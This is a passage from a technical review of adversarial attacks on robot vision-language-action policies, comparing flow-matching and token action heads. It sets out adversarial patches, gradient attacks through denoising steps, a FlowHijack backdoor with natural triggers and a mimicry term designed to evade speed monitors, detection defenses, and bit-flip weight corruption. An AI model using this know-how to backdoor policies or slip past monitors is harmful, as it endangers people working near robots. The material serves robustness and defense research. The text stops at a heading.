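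Even that 5.1-point difference may not reflect robustness, because π0 already leads π0-FAST by almost nine points on LIBERO without disturbances. Guo and colleagues' disturbances narrowed that lead. Both models kept about two thirds of their undisturbed success rate, while OpenVLA kept less than half. However, π0's lead over π0-FAST grew as Guo and colleagues increased the noise in a separate test.

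Which policy scores higher can also depend on the disturbances chosen. π0-FAST scores higher than π0 on LIBERO-Plus overall. In Fei and colleagues' breakdown, π0-FAST succeeded in 66.4% of runs with a changed camera angle, compared with 15.8% for π0, and in 24.8% of runs with an unusual starting pose, compared with 6.6%. But π0 did better under image noise, new lighting and new backgrounds, by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

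### Random noise and an adversary

None of these tests measures how a policy holds up against an attacker, because random disturbances mostly cancel out. Suppose an image has $n$ pixel values, a small change to any one of them shifts a motor command by $g$ times the change, and every value may move up or down by $\varepsilon$. With random signs, the typical total shift is

$$\sqrt{n}\, g\, \varepsilon$$

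An attacker who knows the gradient can choose every sign so that the shifts add up, which gives

$$n\, g\, \varepsilon$$

A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values, so the attacker's shift is about 388 times as large. Real gradients are less even, which reduces the advantage, but it remains large.

*Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared random noise with an optimized disturbance on π0.5. Both could change each pixel value by at most 3 levels out of 255. The random noise caused no extra failures on the main task, while the optimized disturbance lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points. Guo and colleagues used far stronger random image noise, with a standard deviation of 70 levels, and π0 still completed 51.4% of its runs.

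Resistance to noise is a poor guide even to how a policy handles other natural disturbances. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of runs under the strongest Gaussian noise and in none under the strongest defocus blur.

### Following a gradient through ten steps

To attack a flow-matching head, an attacker with the weights needs to know how a change in the image alters the finished action. The image influences every denoising step, because the network computes each velocity from the backbone's features. Let $x$ be the image, $h$ the features, $A_k$ the action chunk after $k$ steps, $v_k$ the velocity at that point and $\delta$ the step size. Differentiating the head's update rule gives

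$$\frac{\partial A_{k+1}}{\partial x} = \left(I + \delta\,\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial A_k}\right)\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial x} + \delta\,\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}$$

The last term is the direct effect of the image on the current step. The term before it carries forward the effect of all earlier steps, and the bracket shows how the velocity field shrinks or enlarges that effect. Repeating the calculation over ten steps gives the gradient of the final action and takes about ten times as much computation as a single step.

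The two-route obstacle example, with demonstrations at -0.4 and +0.4, shows how an early error can grow. From a starting noise value of 0.05, ten steps through the ideal velocity field lead to about 0.37. If an attack changes the velocity by -1 at the first step only, the value after that step is -0.055 instead of 0.045. This difference of 0.10 shrinks to about 0.05 by flow time 0.7, because the field is still drawing both values towards the average of the two routes. The field then starts to separate the routes, and the attacked value ends at about -0.39, so the arm goes round the other side of the obstacle.

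If 0.30 were the only correct action, later steps would correct the same early error, because every later velocity would point toward 0.30 whatever the current value. In an ideal velocity field, an early error therefore does lasting damage only if more than one action is still possible when it occurs.

### A patch aimed at the first step

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked the early denoising steps with a small patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's view. The patch covers about 2% of the image. With access to the weights, they optimized it to change the velocity at the first denoising step as much as possible from its value without the patch. They optimized it only on scenes from LIBERO's Spatial suite, then tested the same patch on all four suites. They intended the patch as a sticker, but in these tests they pasted it into simulated images.

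Their attack success rate counts only runs that the policy would otherwise have completed, which is the correction for ordinary failures used in the previous section. The averages over the four suites were:

| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random colors | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA, adapted | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The π0.5 patches all covered about 8% of the image, as did the EDPA patch on π0, because EDPA had no effect at the smaller size. EDPA disturbs the vision encoder's features and does not use the action head. The original UADA relies on action bins, which a flow-matching head does not have. Tae and Lee therefore rewrote it to push the finished action chunk away from its normal value, using gradients through all ten denoising steps.

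The adapted UADA, which uses the gradient through the full denoising chain, can produce a stronger patch than its average suggests, but it does so unreliably. On π0.5's Spatial suite, its mean failure rate was 34.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points over three random seeds. A spread this large arises when the patch from one seed makes most or all runs fail and the patches from the other two have almost no effect.

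In five runs that Tae and Lee examined, the DRIFT patch made the robot close its gripper after 3.8 control steps on average, compared with about 46 without the patch. The arm kept moving, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm. In one task, they measured the attention from the word "bowl" in the instruction to each part of the wrist image. The patch area received 1.7% of this attention before the patch was added and 28% to 33% afterwards. A simple rule against closing the gripper far from any object would catch this failure, though an attacker who knew the rule could look for a patch that causes a different failure.

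### Why one step was enough

DRIFT's objective covers only the first denoising step, but the patch stays in the image and so affects the features at all ten. Tae and Lee varied the step used to design the patch. Patches designed on any one of the first six steps ruined nearly every run, while those designed on one of the last four ruined almost none. This is probably because the chunk starts as pure noise, so the image features have to supply all the information about what to do. By the late steps, the chunk has mostly taken shape, and the velocity depends less on the image.

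Tae and Lee also applied the patch at a single denoising step and gave the head clean features at the others. An error introduced early first shrank and then grew about threefold, even though every later step used clean features. The obstacle example follows the same pattern. Disturbing the third or fourth step caused the largest immediate error, but that error did not grow more afterwards than an error introduced at the first step.

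Designing the patch on several early steps might seem better still, but it made the attack weaker. Average success on π0 fell from 99.8% with the first step alone to 77.5% with the first three and 79.7% with the first five. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. Each step's gradient $g_k$ gives the pixel changes that would disturb that step most, and the combined objective follows their sum. The share that survives the addition is

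$$R = \frac{\lVert \sum_k g_k \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert g_k \rVert}$$

$R$ equals 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. The gradients of the first and last steps had a cosine similarity of about -0.35, so they partly opposed each other. If two such gradients each have length 1, their sum has length 1.14 instead of 2, so $R$ is 0.57. Over all ten steps, Tae and Lee measured an $R$ of 0.45.

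They then tested this explanation with a method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding the gradients up. For patches designed on three or five steps, the method restored the success rate to 100%. For ten steps, it raised the rate only from 14.9% to 30.9%, so something else must also weaken an attack on the whole chain. The three-step result is also puzzling, because 94% of the gradient remained. Some of the drop in the three-step patches' success rate may be chance, since that rate had a standard deviation of about 28 points over three seeds on the Goal suite.

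DRIFT's patches transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5. A patch made for π0 had an attack success rate of 0.4% on π0.5, or 8.9% at the larger size, and a patch made for π0.5 reached 24.7% on π0. Both models come from the same developer and use flow-matching heads, so a shared head type is not enough for a patch to transfer well.

Heavy JPEG compression of the camera image also cut the attack's success rate to 0–12% on three suites and about 16–21% on the Long suite, while the policy still worked. When Tae and Lee designed a patch to account for the compression, the success rate rose from 2% to 28.7%.

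### The precedent from image classifiers

A similar problem arose in research on image classifiers. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine new defenses and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These defenses left the classifier's weaknesses in place but made them hard to find by following gradients. Attacks designed for each kind of defense bypassed them.

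The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three sources of gradient obfuscation: computation with no usable gradient, randomness, and repeated network evaluations in which each output feeds into the next. A flow-matching head has the last two, since it starts from random noise and evaluates its network ten times. A token head has the first, because picking the most likely token blocks the gradient. Nobody designed these heads as defenses, but they can hinder a poorly adapted attack in the same way.

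It is less clear how far the comparison holds. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes a common sign of gradient obfuscation, which is that attacks without access to the gradients succeed where white-box attacks fail. DRIFT transfers weakly, so it does not show this pattern. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual signs miss some cases, so their absence is weak evidence. Pan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that π0.5's gradients are usable. Their attack on the final action alone, with gradients through the whole chain, lowered success by 98 points. π0 and π0.5 seemed resistant largely because earlier attacks suited them poorly, which can happen without gradient obfuscation in the action head.

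π0-FAST also looked resistant until the DURA attack made it fail in every run. DRIFT made π0 fail in almost every run. The two attacks use patches of different sizes in different positions, so comparing their success rates does not establish which action head is more robust. But the two policies share a backbone design, and each failed almost completely against an attack built for it, so neither head offers much protection against an attacker who has the weights.

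### Disturbing every step, or the result

Pan and colleagues' full attack, TPCA, seems at first to contradict DRIFT. It pushes the final action off course and also disturbs the velocity at every denoising step, of which their version of π0.5 took five. They compared it with an otherwise identical attack on the final action alone, and disturbing every step helped:

| Largest change per pixel value | Drop in success, final action only | Drop in success, TPCA |
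|---|---|---|
| 3 of 255 levels | 98 points | 98 points |
| 2 of 255 levels | 87 points | 91 points |
| 1 of 255 levels | 17 points | 38 points |

These figures come from one task and eight or nine random seeds per row, and the drops varied a lot between seeds. On two other tasks, with changes of one level, TPCA lowered success by 5 points or less. TPCA affected the commands more consistently, shifting them further than the simpler attack did in 25 of 26 paired comparisons on the main task and in all 32 on the other two.

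The difference from DRIFT probably comes from the kind of attack. TPCA computes a new disturbance for the whole image each time the policy plans, so it needs ongoing access to the camera feed but can fit the disturbance to the current scene. A DRIFT patch has to work in every scene with a small, fixed set of pixels, so it is less able to satisfy conflicting gradients. TPCA also keeps the final action as its main target. Nobody has tested the two objectives on the same model under the same conditions.

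### One painted object, two kinds of head

*UniTexture* (Dai, Dai et al., 2026) adapted one attack to both token and flow-matching heads. The attack recolored the surface of a plate or bowl in simulation so that the robot would keep moving upwards, and one texture had to work in all ten tasks of a suite. For OpenVLA, which has a token head, the attack raised the probability of the token for "up". For π0.5, which has a flow-matching head, it moved the predicted velocity at a randomly chosen flow time closer to the velocity that leads to an upward movement, which avoids differentiating through the whole denoising chain.

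As a control, they painted the object with random colors. These are the averages over both objects and two suites, Spatial and Goal:

| Appearance of the object | OpenVLA success | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 98% |
| Random texture | 66% | 97% |
| Optimized texture | 41% | 56% |

OpenVLA ended with the lower success rate, but a random texture had already reduced its rate by 16 points. Optimizing the texture reduced success by about another 24 points for OpenVLA and 41 for π0.5. π0.5 was therefore much more robust to an odd-looking bowl, but this did not help it against a texture that Dai and colleagues had designed for it.

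The attack also shifted π0.5's vertical command upwards by an average of 0.05 to 0.18 on a scale from -1 to 1. OpenVLA's shifted by between -0.02 and 0.03, so the robot often failed without moving in the attacker's chosen direction. Dai and colleagues suggest that a changed token disrupts the ones generated after it. The losses may also contribute, because cross-entropy, unlike the squared error used on π0.5, does not account for how close a wrong action is to the target. If so, a continuous head may be easier for an attacker to steer, and steering matters more than failure when the robot works near people.

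The two models also differ in backbone, training data and chunk length, and π0.5 sees the painted object through two cameras, so the contrast may not come from the action head. Textures made for π0.5 cut OpenVLA's success to between 26% and 61%, while textures made for OpenVLA left π0.5's success at 92% or higher, which again fits OpenVLA's general sensitivity to appearance. The harm also depended on which way the attacker tried to move the robot. With a painted plate in the Spatial suite, π0.5 succeeded in 33% of runs when Dai and colleagues tried to push it upward and in 91% when they tried to push it downward, probably because a robot reaching for an object on a table has to go down anyway.

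### The earlier result for diffusion policies

Attacks on a single denoising step predate all of these experiments. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) used one against the original diffusion policies of Chi and colleagues, which have no language-model backbone. They thought the gradient through the full denoising chain took too much computation, especially for an attack that has to keep up with a moving robot. Instead they took a good action, added a random amount of noise, and altered the image so that the network predicted the noise incorrectly. The network then removes the wrong noise and produces a wrong action.

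Chen and colleagues tested policies trained on ten sets of demonstrations, covering six tasks. The transformer-based policies had an average score of 0.84 with clean images, where 1 is perfect, and 0.82 with random noise added. When the researchers recalculated the disturbance for each new image and aimed it at a chosen bad action, the average fell to 0.01. Using one fixed disturbance for all images was less reliable, and one policy still succeeded in 94% of runs on a task that only required lifting an object.

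There was already evidence in 2024 that a denoising head can withstand noise and still fail completely against an attack tailored to it. Guo and colleagues did not include such an attack in their tests a year later.

### A backdoor in the velocity field

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead attacks flow-matching policies during training. The assumed attacker fine-tunes a public model such as π0, plants a backdoor, and releases the result as an improved version. The triggers are ordinary things a camera might see. Some are object states, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, and others are background details, such as a potted plant or a person wearing a watch.

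The training loss has three parts:

- The normal flow-matching loss on clean demonstrations keeps the policy useful.
- The backdoor loss applies when the trigger is present, and only at early flow times. It teaches the network to predict the velocity towards a harmful action.
- A mimicry term keeps the size of the velocity close to normal, so that the backdoor changes the direction of the motion more than its speed.

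The harmful action either sends the arm to a fixed pose or is the correct action plus a small constant offset, which makes the gripper arrive slightly out of place and miss the object.

An and colleagues compared FlowHijack with their own adaptation of BadVLA, the backdoor for token policies. They define attack success as the share of tasks that fail when the trigger is present. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites, using the offset version of FlowHijack:

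| Trigger | BadVLA, adapted to π0 | FlowHijack |
|---|---|---|
| White square | 98.8% | 91.6% |
| State of an object | 38.9% | 82.2% |
| Background object or detail | 41.3% | 88.9% |

BadVLA did slightly better than FlowHijack with a conspicuous trigger and much worse with natural ones. It trains the backbone to produce very different features for images with and without the trigger, which is difficult when the images differ only in whether a cup is upside down. FlowHijack's loss acts on the velocity instead. But the backbone must still distinguish an upside-down cup from an upright one, and An and colleagues fine-tuned the backbone along with the head, so some or all of the backdoor could be in the backbone.

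Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the backdoor. Without the object-state trigger, the backdoored policy succeeded in 93.9% of runs, compared with 94.2% for the original. The trigger was also specific. An upside-down cup set off the backdoor every time on the Goal suite, while the policy failed only about 10% of the time when the cup was upright or on its side.

### How normal the motion looks

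An and colleagues judged the motion by its speed. In one task, placing a bowl on a plate, the normal policy sped up and slowed down smoothly. A backdoored policy without the mimicry term moved jerkily and reached about three times the normal peak speed. With the term, its speed closely followed the normal curve. The reported normal peak of 6 to 7 meters per second is implausibly fast for a tabletop arm, so only the relative speeds are informative. Adding the mimicry term lowered the attack's success by at most about two points on any suite.

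This would defeat a monitor that looks for unusual speeds. A person watching the robot might still notice the attack, since the robot misses the object, but An and colleagues did not test this. They tested a filter that rejects any movement ending too far from the target. With a limit of 10 cm, the filter cut the success of the fixed-pose version from 100% to 17.8%, but the offset version still succeeded 82.2% of the time because its movements end close to the target. Further training on clean data helped only partly. After 10,000 steps, the fixed-pose backdoor still worked in 67.7% of runs on the Goal suite.

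### Why the backdoor needs more than the first step

FlowHijack depends on the range of flow times that its backdoor loss covers. On the Goal suite, An and colleagues reported these rates:

| Flow times covered by the backdoor loss | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 23.9% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 57.4% |
| 0 to 0.4 | 100% |
| 0 to 0.6 | 100% |

The widest range they tried, 0 to 0.8, also gave 100%, but the policy did slightly worse at its normal tasks, so they chose 0 to 0.4. With ten denoising steps, this covers roughly the first four.

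DRIFT needs only the first step because it does not change the network. The network already responds badly to some images, and the first step is a good place to search for one. Once the patch is in view, it corrupts the features that all ten steps use. FlowHijack, by contrast, has to create a new bad response. An and colleagues, like Tae and Lee, argue that a narrow range gives training too little signal to learn a consistent harmful velocity field. The steps outside the range may also undo an early error if they still lead to the correct action, as the later steps do in the example with 0.30 as the only answer.

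The success at 0.4 is therefore a little surprising, since the later steps could still correct the course. An and colleagues attribute it to early steps choosing the overall movement and later steps refining whatever movement they receive. Another possibility is that the harmful behavior spreads to flow times where they never trained it. The network uses the same weights at every flow time, and the clean demonstrations do not show it what to do late in the process when the trigger is present. Comparing the velocities at each step with and without the trigger would help separate the two explanations and show whether a defender who inspects only the late steps could find the backdoor.

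## A patch that carries over from one action head to another

DRIFT's patches transferred poorly even between π0 and π0.5, which both have flow-matching heads. Other patches can disrupt a policy whose action head differs from that of the model they were optimized on, because they interfere with the policy's visual processing. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built an attack called UPA-RFAS to do this. They optimized a patch on OpenVLA, using its visual features and attention but not its actions, and tested it on OpenVLA-OFT, which has a regression head instead of a token head.

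This is close to a natural experiment on the action head, because OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. But the fine-tuning also added action chunks and, in the version that Lu and colleagues cite, wrist-camera images and joint readings.

### What the patch is trained to do

The patch covers 5% of the image, and its training has four parts:

- A feature objective pushes the visual features of the patched image away from those of the clean image. One term increases the size of the change and another controls its direction.
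- A hardening step adds an invisible change to each image that works against the patch, so that the patch has to rely on effects that are hard to undo.
- An attention objective draws the attention of the most important instruction words to the patch.
- A meaning objective makes the patch's features resemble words such as "put" and "left", and makes them less like the current instruction.

Lu and colleagues used two surrogates, meaning models on which an attacker builds a patch for use elsewhere. One was OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's Long suite, and the other was OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots. They call the second setting "physical", but they still scored it in the LIBERO simulator. The table gives average success rates over the four suites, with UADA, the attack on OpenVLA's action bins, for comparison:

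| Policy tested | No patch | UADA, LIBERO surrogate | UPA-RFAS, LIBERO surrogate | UADA, real-data surrogate | UPA-RFAS, real-data surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.00% | 61.25% | 43.50% | 84.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 91.50% | 86.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% |

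UPA-RFAS is no stronger than UADA on OpenVLA itself, but it leaves much lower success rates on OpenVLA-OFT. However, UADA also lowered the jointly trained model's success by 57 points, even though that model has no bins. Changing the action head therefore does not by itself stop a patch designed for tokens.

Training data seem to matter at least as much as the action head. The two kinds of OpenVLA-OFT have the same head, yet UPA-RFAS left one with 5.75% success and the other with 43.50%. With the surrogate fine-tuned on the Long suite, UADA left the separately trained Long model with 4% success and the Object model with 90%. With the real-data surrogate, it left the same Long model with 90%. A patch built on a token head can disable a regression head almost completely when both models learned from the same demonstrations.

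The results for π0 are much weaker. Its success rate fell by only 6 to 8.5 points. Lu and colleagues did not test π0 with a harmless patch, but in another study, described below, patches of random noise raised its failure rate by about 5 points, so covering part of the image could alone explain most of the drop. π0 also differs from OpenVLA in much more than its action head, so these results don't show that flow matching made it resistant.

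Lu and colleagues also ran a small trial on a real arm, testing three tasks three times each. The robot failed every run with the patch in view, wherever they placed it, but they don't report any runs with a harmless patch for comparison.

### The shared-feature argument

Lu and colleagues explain the transfer by arguing that related policies represent images in similar ways. They assume that a linear map $A$ converts the surrogate's visual features into the target's, apart from a residual. If a patch moves the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$, then the target's features move by $\Delta g$, where

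$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which the map scales any vector's length, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the patch can cause in the residual. Suppose the patch moves the surrogate's features by 10 units and $\varepsilon$ is 2. If $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is 0.5, the target's features must move by at least 3 units. If it is 0.1, the lower bound is -1, which doesn't guarantee any movement.

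When Lu and colleagues fitted such a map, it explained about 65% of the variance in the target's features. That overlap is substantial, but the other 35% is residual, which a patch may disturb more than ordinary images do. Maps between large sets of features also often shrink some directions almost to zero. The formula therefore gives reason to expect some transfer but does not guarantee it, and it does not specify how far the features must move before the robot fails.

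An ablation shows more directly that nearly all of the transfer came from disturbing the visual features. On the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT models, with patches from the real-data surrogate, the full attack left 61.50% success. Without the feature objective, success rose to 85.75%, about the same as under UADA. Dropping the hardening step, the attention objective or the meaning objective changed success by at most two percentage points, or eight runs out of 400. The direction of the disturbance mattered more than its size, since success rose to 70.75% without the direction term and only to 64.00% without the size term.

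### An attack that needs only the encoder

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents EDPA, an attack that changes the features of each part of the image and disturbs how well they match the words of the instruction. EDPA goes further in that it needs the encoders' weights but not the language model, the action head or any knowledge of the robot, so the same method works on all three kinds of head.

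They built a patch for each policy and, separately, a patch from the base model before its fine-tuning on LIBERO. These are average failure rates over the four suites:

| Condition | OpenVLA (token) | OpenVLA-OFT (regression) | π0 (flow matching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| EDPA, built on the base model | 75.1% | 29.8% | 23.9% |
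| EDPA, built on the policy itself | 100% | 64.8% | 46.1% |

The ranking looks like an effect of the action head, but Xu and colleagues suggest it may come from the camera views used in training. All their patches came to resemble parts of a robot arm, and they suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on how an arm looks from a fixed camera. OpenVLA sees only that view. OpenVLA-OFT adds a wrist camera during fine-tuning, after the encoder has learned this reliance, while π0 has wrist images from the start of its robot training. The ranking fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by training the same policy with and without early wrist images.

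EDPA also had a modest effect on π0 in Tae and Lee's comparison, where DRIFT was far stronger. An encoder attack is easy to apply to a new head, but it can be much weaker than an attack designed for that head.

### Convincing the policy that its arm is elsewhere

*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a patch's resemblance to a robot arm. The patch suppresses the real arm's visual features and imitates them at its own location. If the policy misidentifies the patch as its gripper, it plans every movement from the wrong starting point.

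Fu and colleagues built patches on OpenVLA and tested them on two policies that represent actions differently. UniVLA predicts actions in a code learned from video, and CronusVLA predicts continuous actions from several frames. VLA-Hijack raised UniVLA's average failure rate from 5% to 74%, but CronusVLA's only from 8% to 21%. With UADA, the failure rates were 18% for UniVLA and 13% for CronusVLA. Fu and colleagues argue that attacks on the action output overfit to one head. CronusVLA's result suggests that attacks on perception also have limits, even when they do not use the head.

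In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) later optimized VLA-Hijack for π0 and lowered that policy's average success from 92% to 21%. When they pasted an ordinary, unoptimized picture of a second robot arm into the scene, OpenVLA's success fell from 68% to 4% and π0's from 92% to 45%. A misleading but natural-looking image can therefore disrupt both a token head and a flow-matching head.

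### Building the patch on an ancestor

All of these attacks need a robot policy or its encoders. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could succeed with only the public vision-language model that the developers built the policy from. This attack is black-box because the attacker has no access to the target's weights.

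One part of the attack scrambles the visual features just before they enter the language model. At a middle layer of the language model, the other part weakens the evidence for the object, attribute or spatial relation that the instruction refers to. It finds this evidence by measuring how closely the features at each image position match the model's representation of the relevant words.

The table shows average success rates on LIBERO. The patches covered 5% of the image and appeared at random places.

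| Policy | Ancestor | No patch | Random noise | Patch built on the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma-3B | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

Random noise accounts for more than half of the total drop on OpenVLA and UniVLA. Optimizing the patch adds about 16 points to the drop on OpenVLA and 22 on UniVLA, so a comparison with no patch overstates the effect of optimization. Patches optimized on photographs of real robots worked about as well in the simulator, so the attacker does not need images from the target's surroundings.

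The patch's effect depends on building it on the right ancestor model. When Pang and colleagues built it on PaliGemma instead, OpenVLA's success rate was 48.7%, no different from its rate with random noise. The rate was 43.8% with a patch built on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but not its vision encoders. A shared language model therefore gives an attacker only a small part of the benefit of using the right ancestor.

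π0.5 barely reacted even to a patch from its true ancestor. Pang and colleagues propose two reasons: robot training may have changed PaliGemma's features too much, and the repeated denoising steps may smooth out the disturbance. Their experiment cannot separate the two, and π0.5 also has a second camera. The smoothing explanation seems the weaker one. DRIFT made π0.5 fail in almost every run, and VLA-Hijack did severe damage to π0 through its visual features, so a flow-matching head does not generally remove such disturbances. A useful test of the head's role would be to try the same PaliGemma patch on π0 and π0-FAST.

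### Which attacks cross between heads

Attacks on shared perception can transfer between action heads, while attacks fitted to one head's computation usually transfer poorly. However, the attacker's loss does not fully determine how the finished patch works. UADA's loss targets the actions, yet its patches often look like a gripper. Wang, Xu and Li found strong robot-like features at the position of a UADA patch, which suggests that the patch works partly by misleading the encoder.

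In Pang and colleagues' tests, a UADA patch optimized on OpenVLA with real-robot images lowered π0.5's success to 82.9%, a larger drop than any patch built on π0.5's own ancestor caused. The UADA patch came from a different backbone and a different kind of action head, so shared ancestry can't explain its effect. The patch may have worked by acting as a false gripper.

Comparisons with UADA also depend on who implemented it. Lu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both built UADA patches on the OpenVLA model trained on real-robot data, then tested them on the versions fine-tuned for LIBERO. Lu and colleagues reported 100% failure, while Fu and colleagues reported about 36%, barely above the rate for random noise. The size of feature attacks' advantage over action attacks is therefore uncertain. The cleanest way to measure it would be to test each patch on the three OpenVLA versions that Kim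 and colleagues trained with binned, regression and diffusion heads.

### Defending the part that policies share

If the weakness lies in the encoder, a defender can repair it without changing the action head. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder with the loss

$$L = \alpha\,\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(v')-E_0(v)\rVert^2$$

where $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ is the new one, $v$ is a clean image and $v'$ is the same image with an EDPA patch. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, so the rest of the policy still works. The second teaches the encoder to produce those same features when a patch is present.

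With the hardened encoder, random noise caused almost no extra failures (27.2%, compared with 26.8% for clean images). The average failure rate fell from 100% to 65.8% under EDPA and from 97.4% to 78.3% under UADA. The robot still failed most of its tasks under both attacks, and on the Long suite it failed 91% of runs under EDPA. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they built new patches against the hardened encoder, as a determined attacker would. They also tested the defense only on OpenVLA, so its value for regression and flow-matching heads is still only a prediction.

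Wang, Xu and Li use the robot's joint sensors instead, whose readings a camera patch cannot change. From these readings and the camera's known position, their detector calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It compares that location with the place where the encoder's features look most like a robot. If the two are too far apart, it raises an alarm and hides the suspicious parts of the image from the encoder until the mismatch shrinks.

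The defense needs no retraining and works with both a token head and a flow-matching head. It flagged 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. Under VLA-Hijack, it raised π0's average success from 21% to 89%. On a real arm running OpenVLA, a patch cut success from 19 of 20 trials to 5 of 20, and the defense raised it to 16 of 20. The false alarms did little harm because the defense responds to an alarm by hiding part of the image. If each alarm stopped the robot instead, a rate of 1.7% per image could interrupt many normal runs.

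Wang, Xu and Li also tried to evade their own detector, on OpenVLA but not on π0, by adding its score to UADA's loss. The patches that escaped detection did little more damage than random noise. The detector also depends on an accurate camera position, so a knocked camera can set it off. It is useful to know that the camera has moved, but the alarm could be mistaken for a sign of an attack.

A patch that hides the target object but leaves the arm's features intact could get past this check. Pang and colleagues' attack on object evidence suggests such a patch may be possible, although their attack also disturbs the rest of the image. They propose comparing the policy's perception with the output of a separate object detector, but have not tested this.

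## Corrupted weight bits in four policies

An attacker who can alter a policy's stored weights doesn't need to put anything in front of its camera, so defenses that look for suspicious images won't help. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted how many bit flips it takes to disable four policies with 8-bit weights: OpenVLA (token action head), OpenVLA-OFT (regression head), and π0 and π0.5 (flow-matching heads). The token and regression policies failed after one to five well-chosen flips, and the flow-matching policies after roughly 100 to 300.

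These policies differ in more than their action heads. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT use Llama 2, while π0 and π0.5 use the smaller PaliGemma and generate actions in a separate expert. Training data, camera views and chunk length also differ.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Storing each weight as an 8-bit integer makes a policy small enough for a robot's onboard computer. Each row of a weight matrix has a scale factor $s$, equal to the row's largest absolute weight divided by 127. Each stored integer is the weight divided by $s$, rounded to the nearest whole number, and the policy multiplies that integer by $s$ when it uses the weight.

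Suppose the largest weight in a row is 0.254, so $s$ is 0.002. A weight of 0.030 becomes the integer 15, or 00001111 in binary. Flipping the last bit gives 14, or a weight of 0.028. Flipping the bit worth 64 gives 79, or a weight of 0.158. The first bit is worth -128, so flipping it gives -113, or a weight of -0.226. No flip can change a weight by more than $128s$, which is just above the size of the largest weight in the row.

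Weights in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, have no such limit. Flipping the top bit of the exponent would turn a weight of 0.030 into about $10^{37}$. When Gao and colleagues flipped ten or more random bits in a 16-bit OpenVLA-OFT, the policy produced invalid numbers. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 68 random flips reduced the same policy's success to zero. With 8-bit weights, 300 random flips changed OpenVLA-OFT's actions by only about 0.004, compared with a typical action size of 0.804, so an attacker has to choose the bits carefully.

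### What the attacker needs

Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the policy's design, its stored weights and their scale factors, and has a few recorded observations. The attacker cannot change the training, the camera images or the scale factors. The robot's memory has no effective check for altered data, and an untrusted program may share that memory.

Such a program might use Rowhammer, a technique that accesses one row of memory cells so often that cells in neighboring rows lose charge and flip. Gao and colleagues instead changed the bits in software, so their counts measure how sensitive the policies are to corruption but not how easily an attacker could cause it.

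Hardware attacks that flip memory bits have advanced quickly. *GPUHammer* (2025) tested three graphics processors and produced eight flips on one and none on the other two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reached about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation models and defeated the error-correcting memory on one of them. *GPUBreach* (2026) identified two cloud providers that left this protection off by default.

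Even at the highest of these rates, flips affect only about one bit in 23,000. An attacker would have to place the policy's critical weights in vulnerable memory cells, which is much harder for 100 chosen bits than for three.

### Finding the damaging bits

The search starts with a direction $u$ in the space of actions, such as making every command larger. For each weight $w$, the gradient gives the rate at which the action $a$ moves in that direction as the weight changes. Multiplying the gradient by the change $\Delta w$ that a flip would cause gives the flip's predicted effect:

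$$G = \Delta w \cdot \frac{\partial (a \cdot u)}{\partial w}$$

If the gradient for the weight of 0.030 is -0.5, flipping its first bit should move the action by 0.128, and flipping its last bit by 0.001. The search keeps the most damaging bit of each weight and then selects the weights with the highest $G$. Gao and colleagues used the expected value of the bins for the token head, as UADA does, and followed the gradient through every denoising step for the flow-matching heads. The calculation treats each flip as independent, so it can miss combinations that do more damage together.

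### How many flips each policy survived

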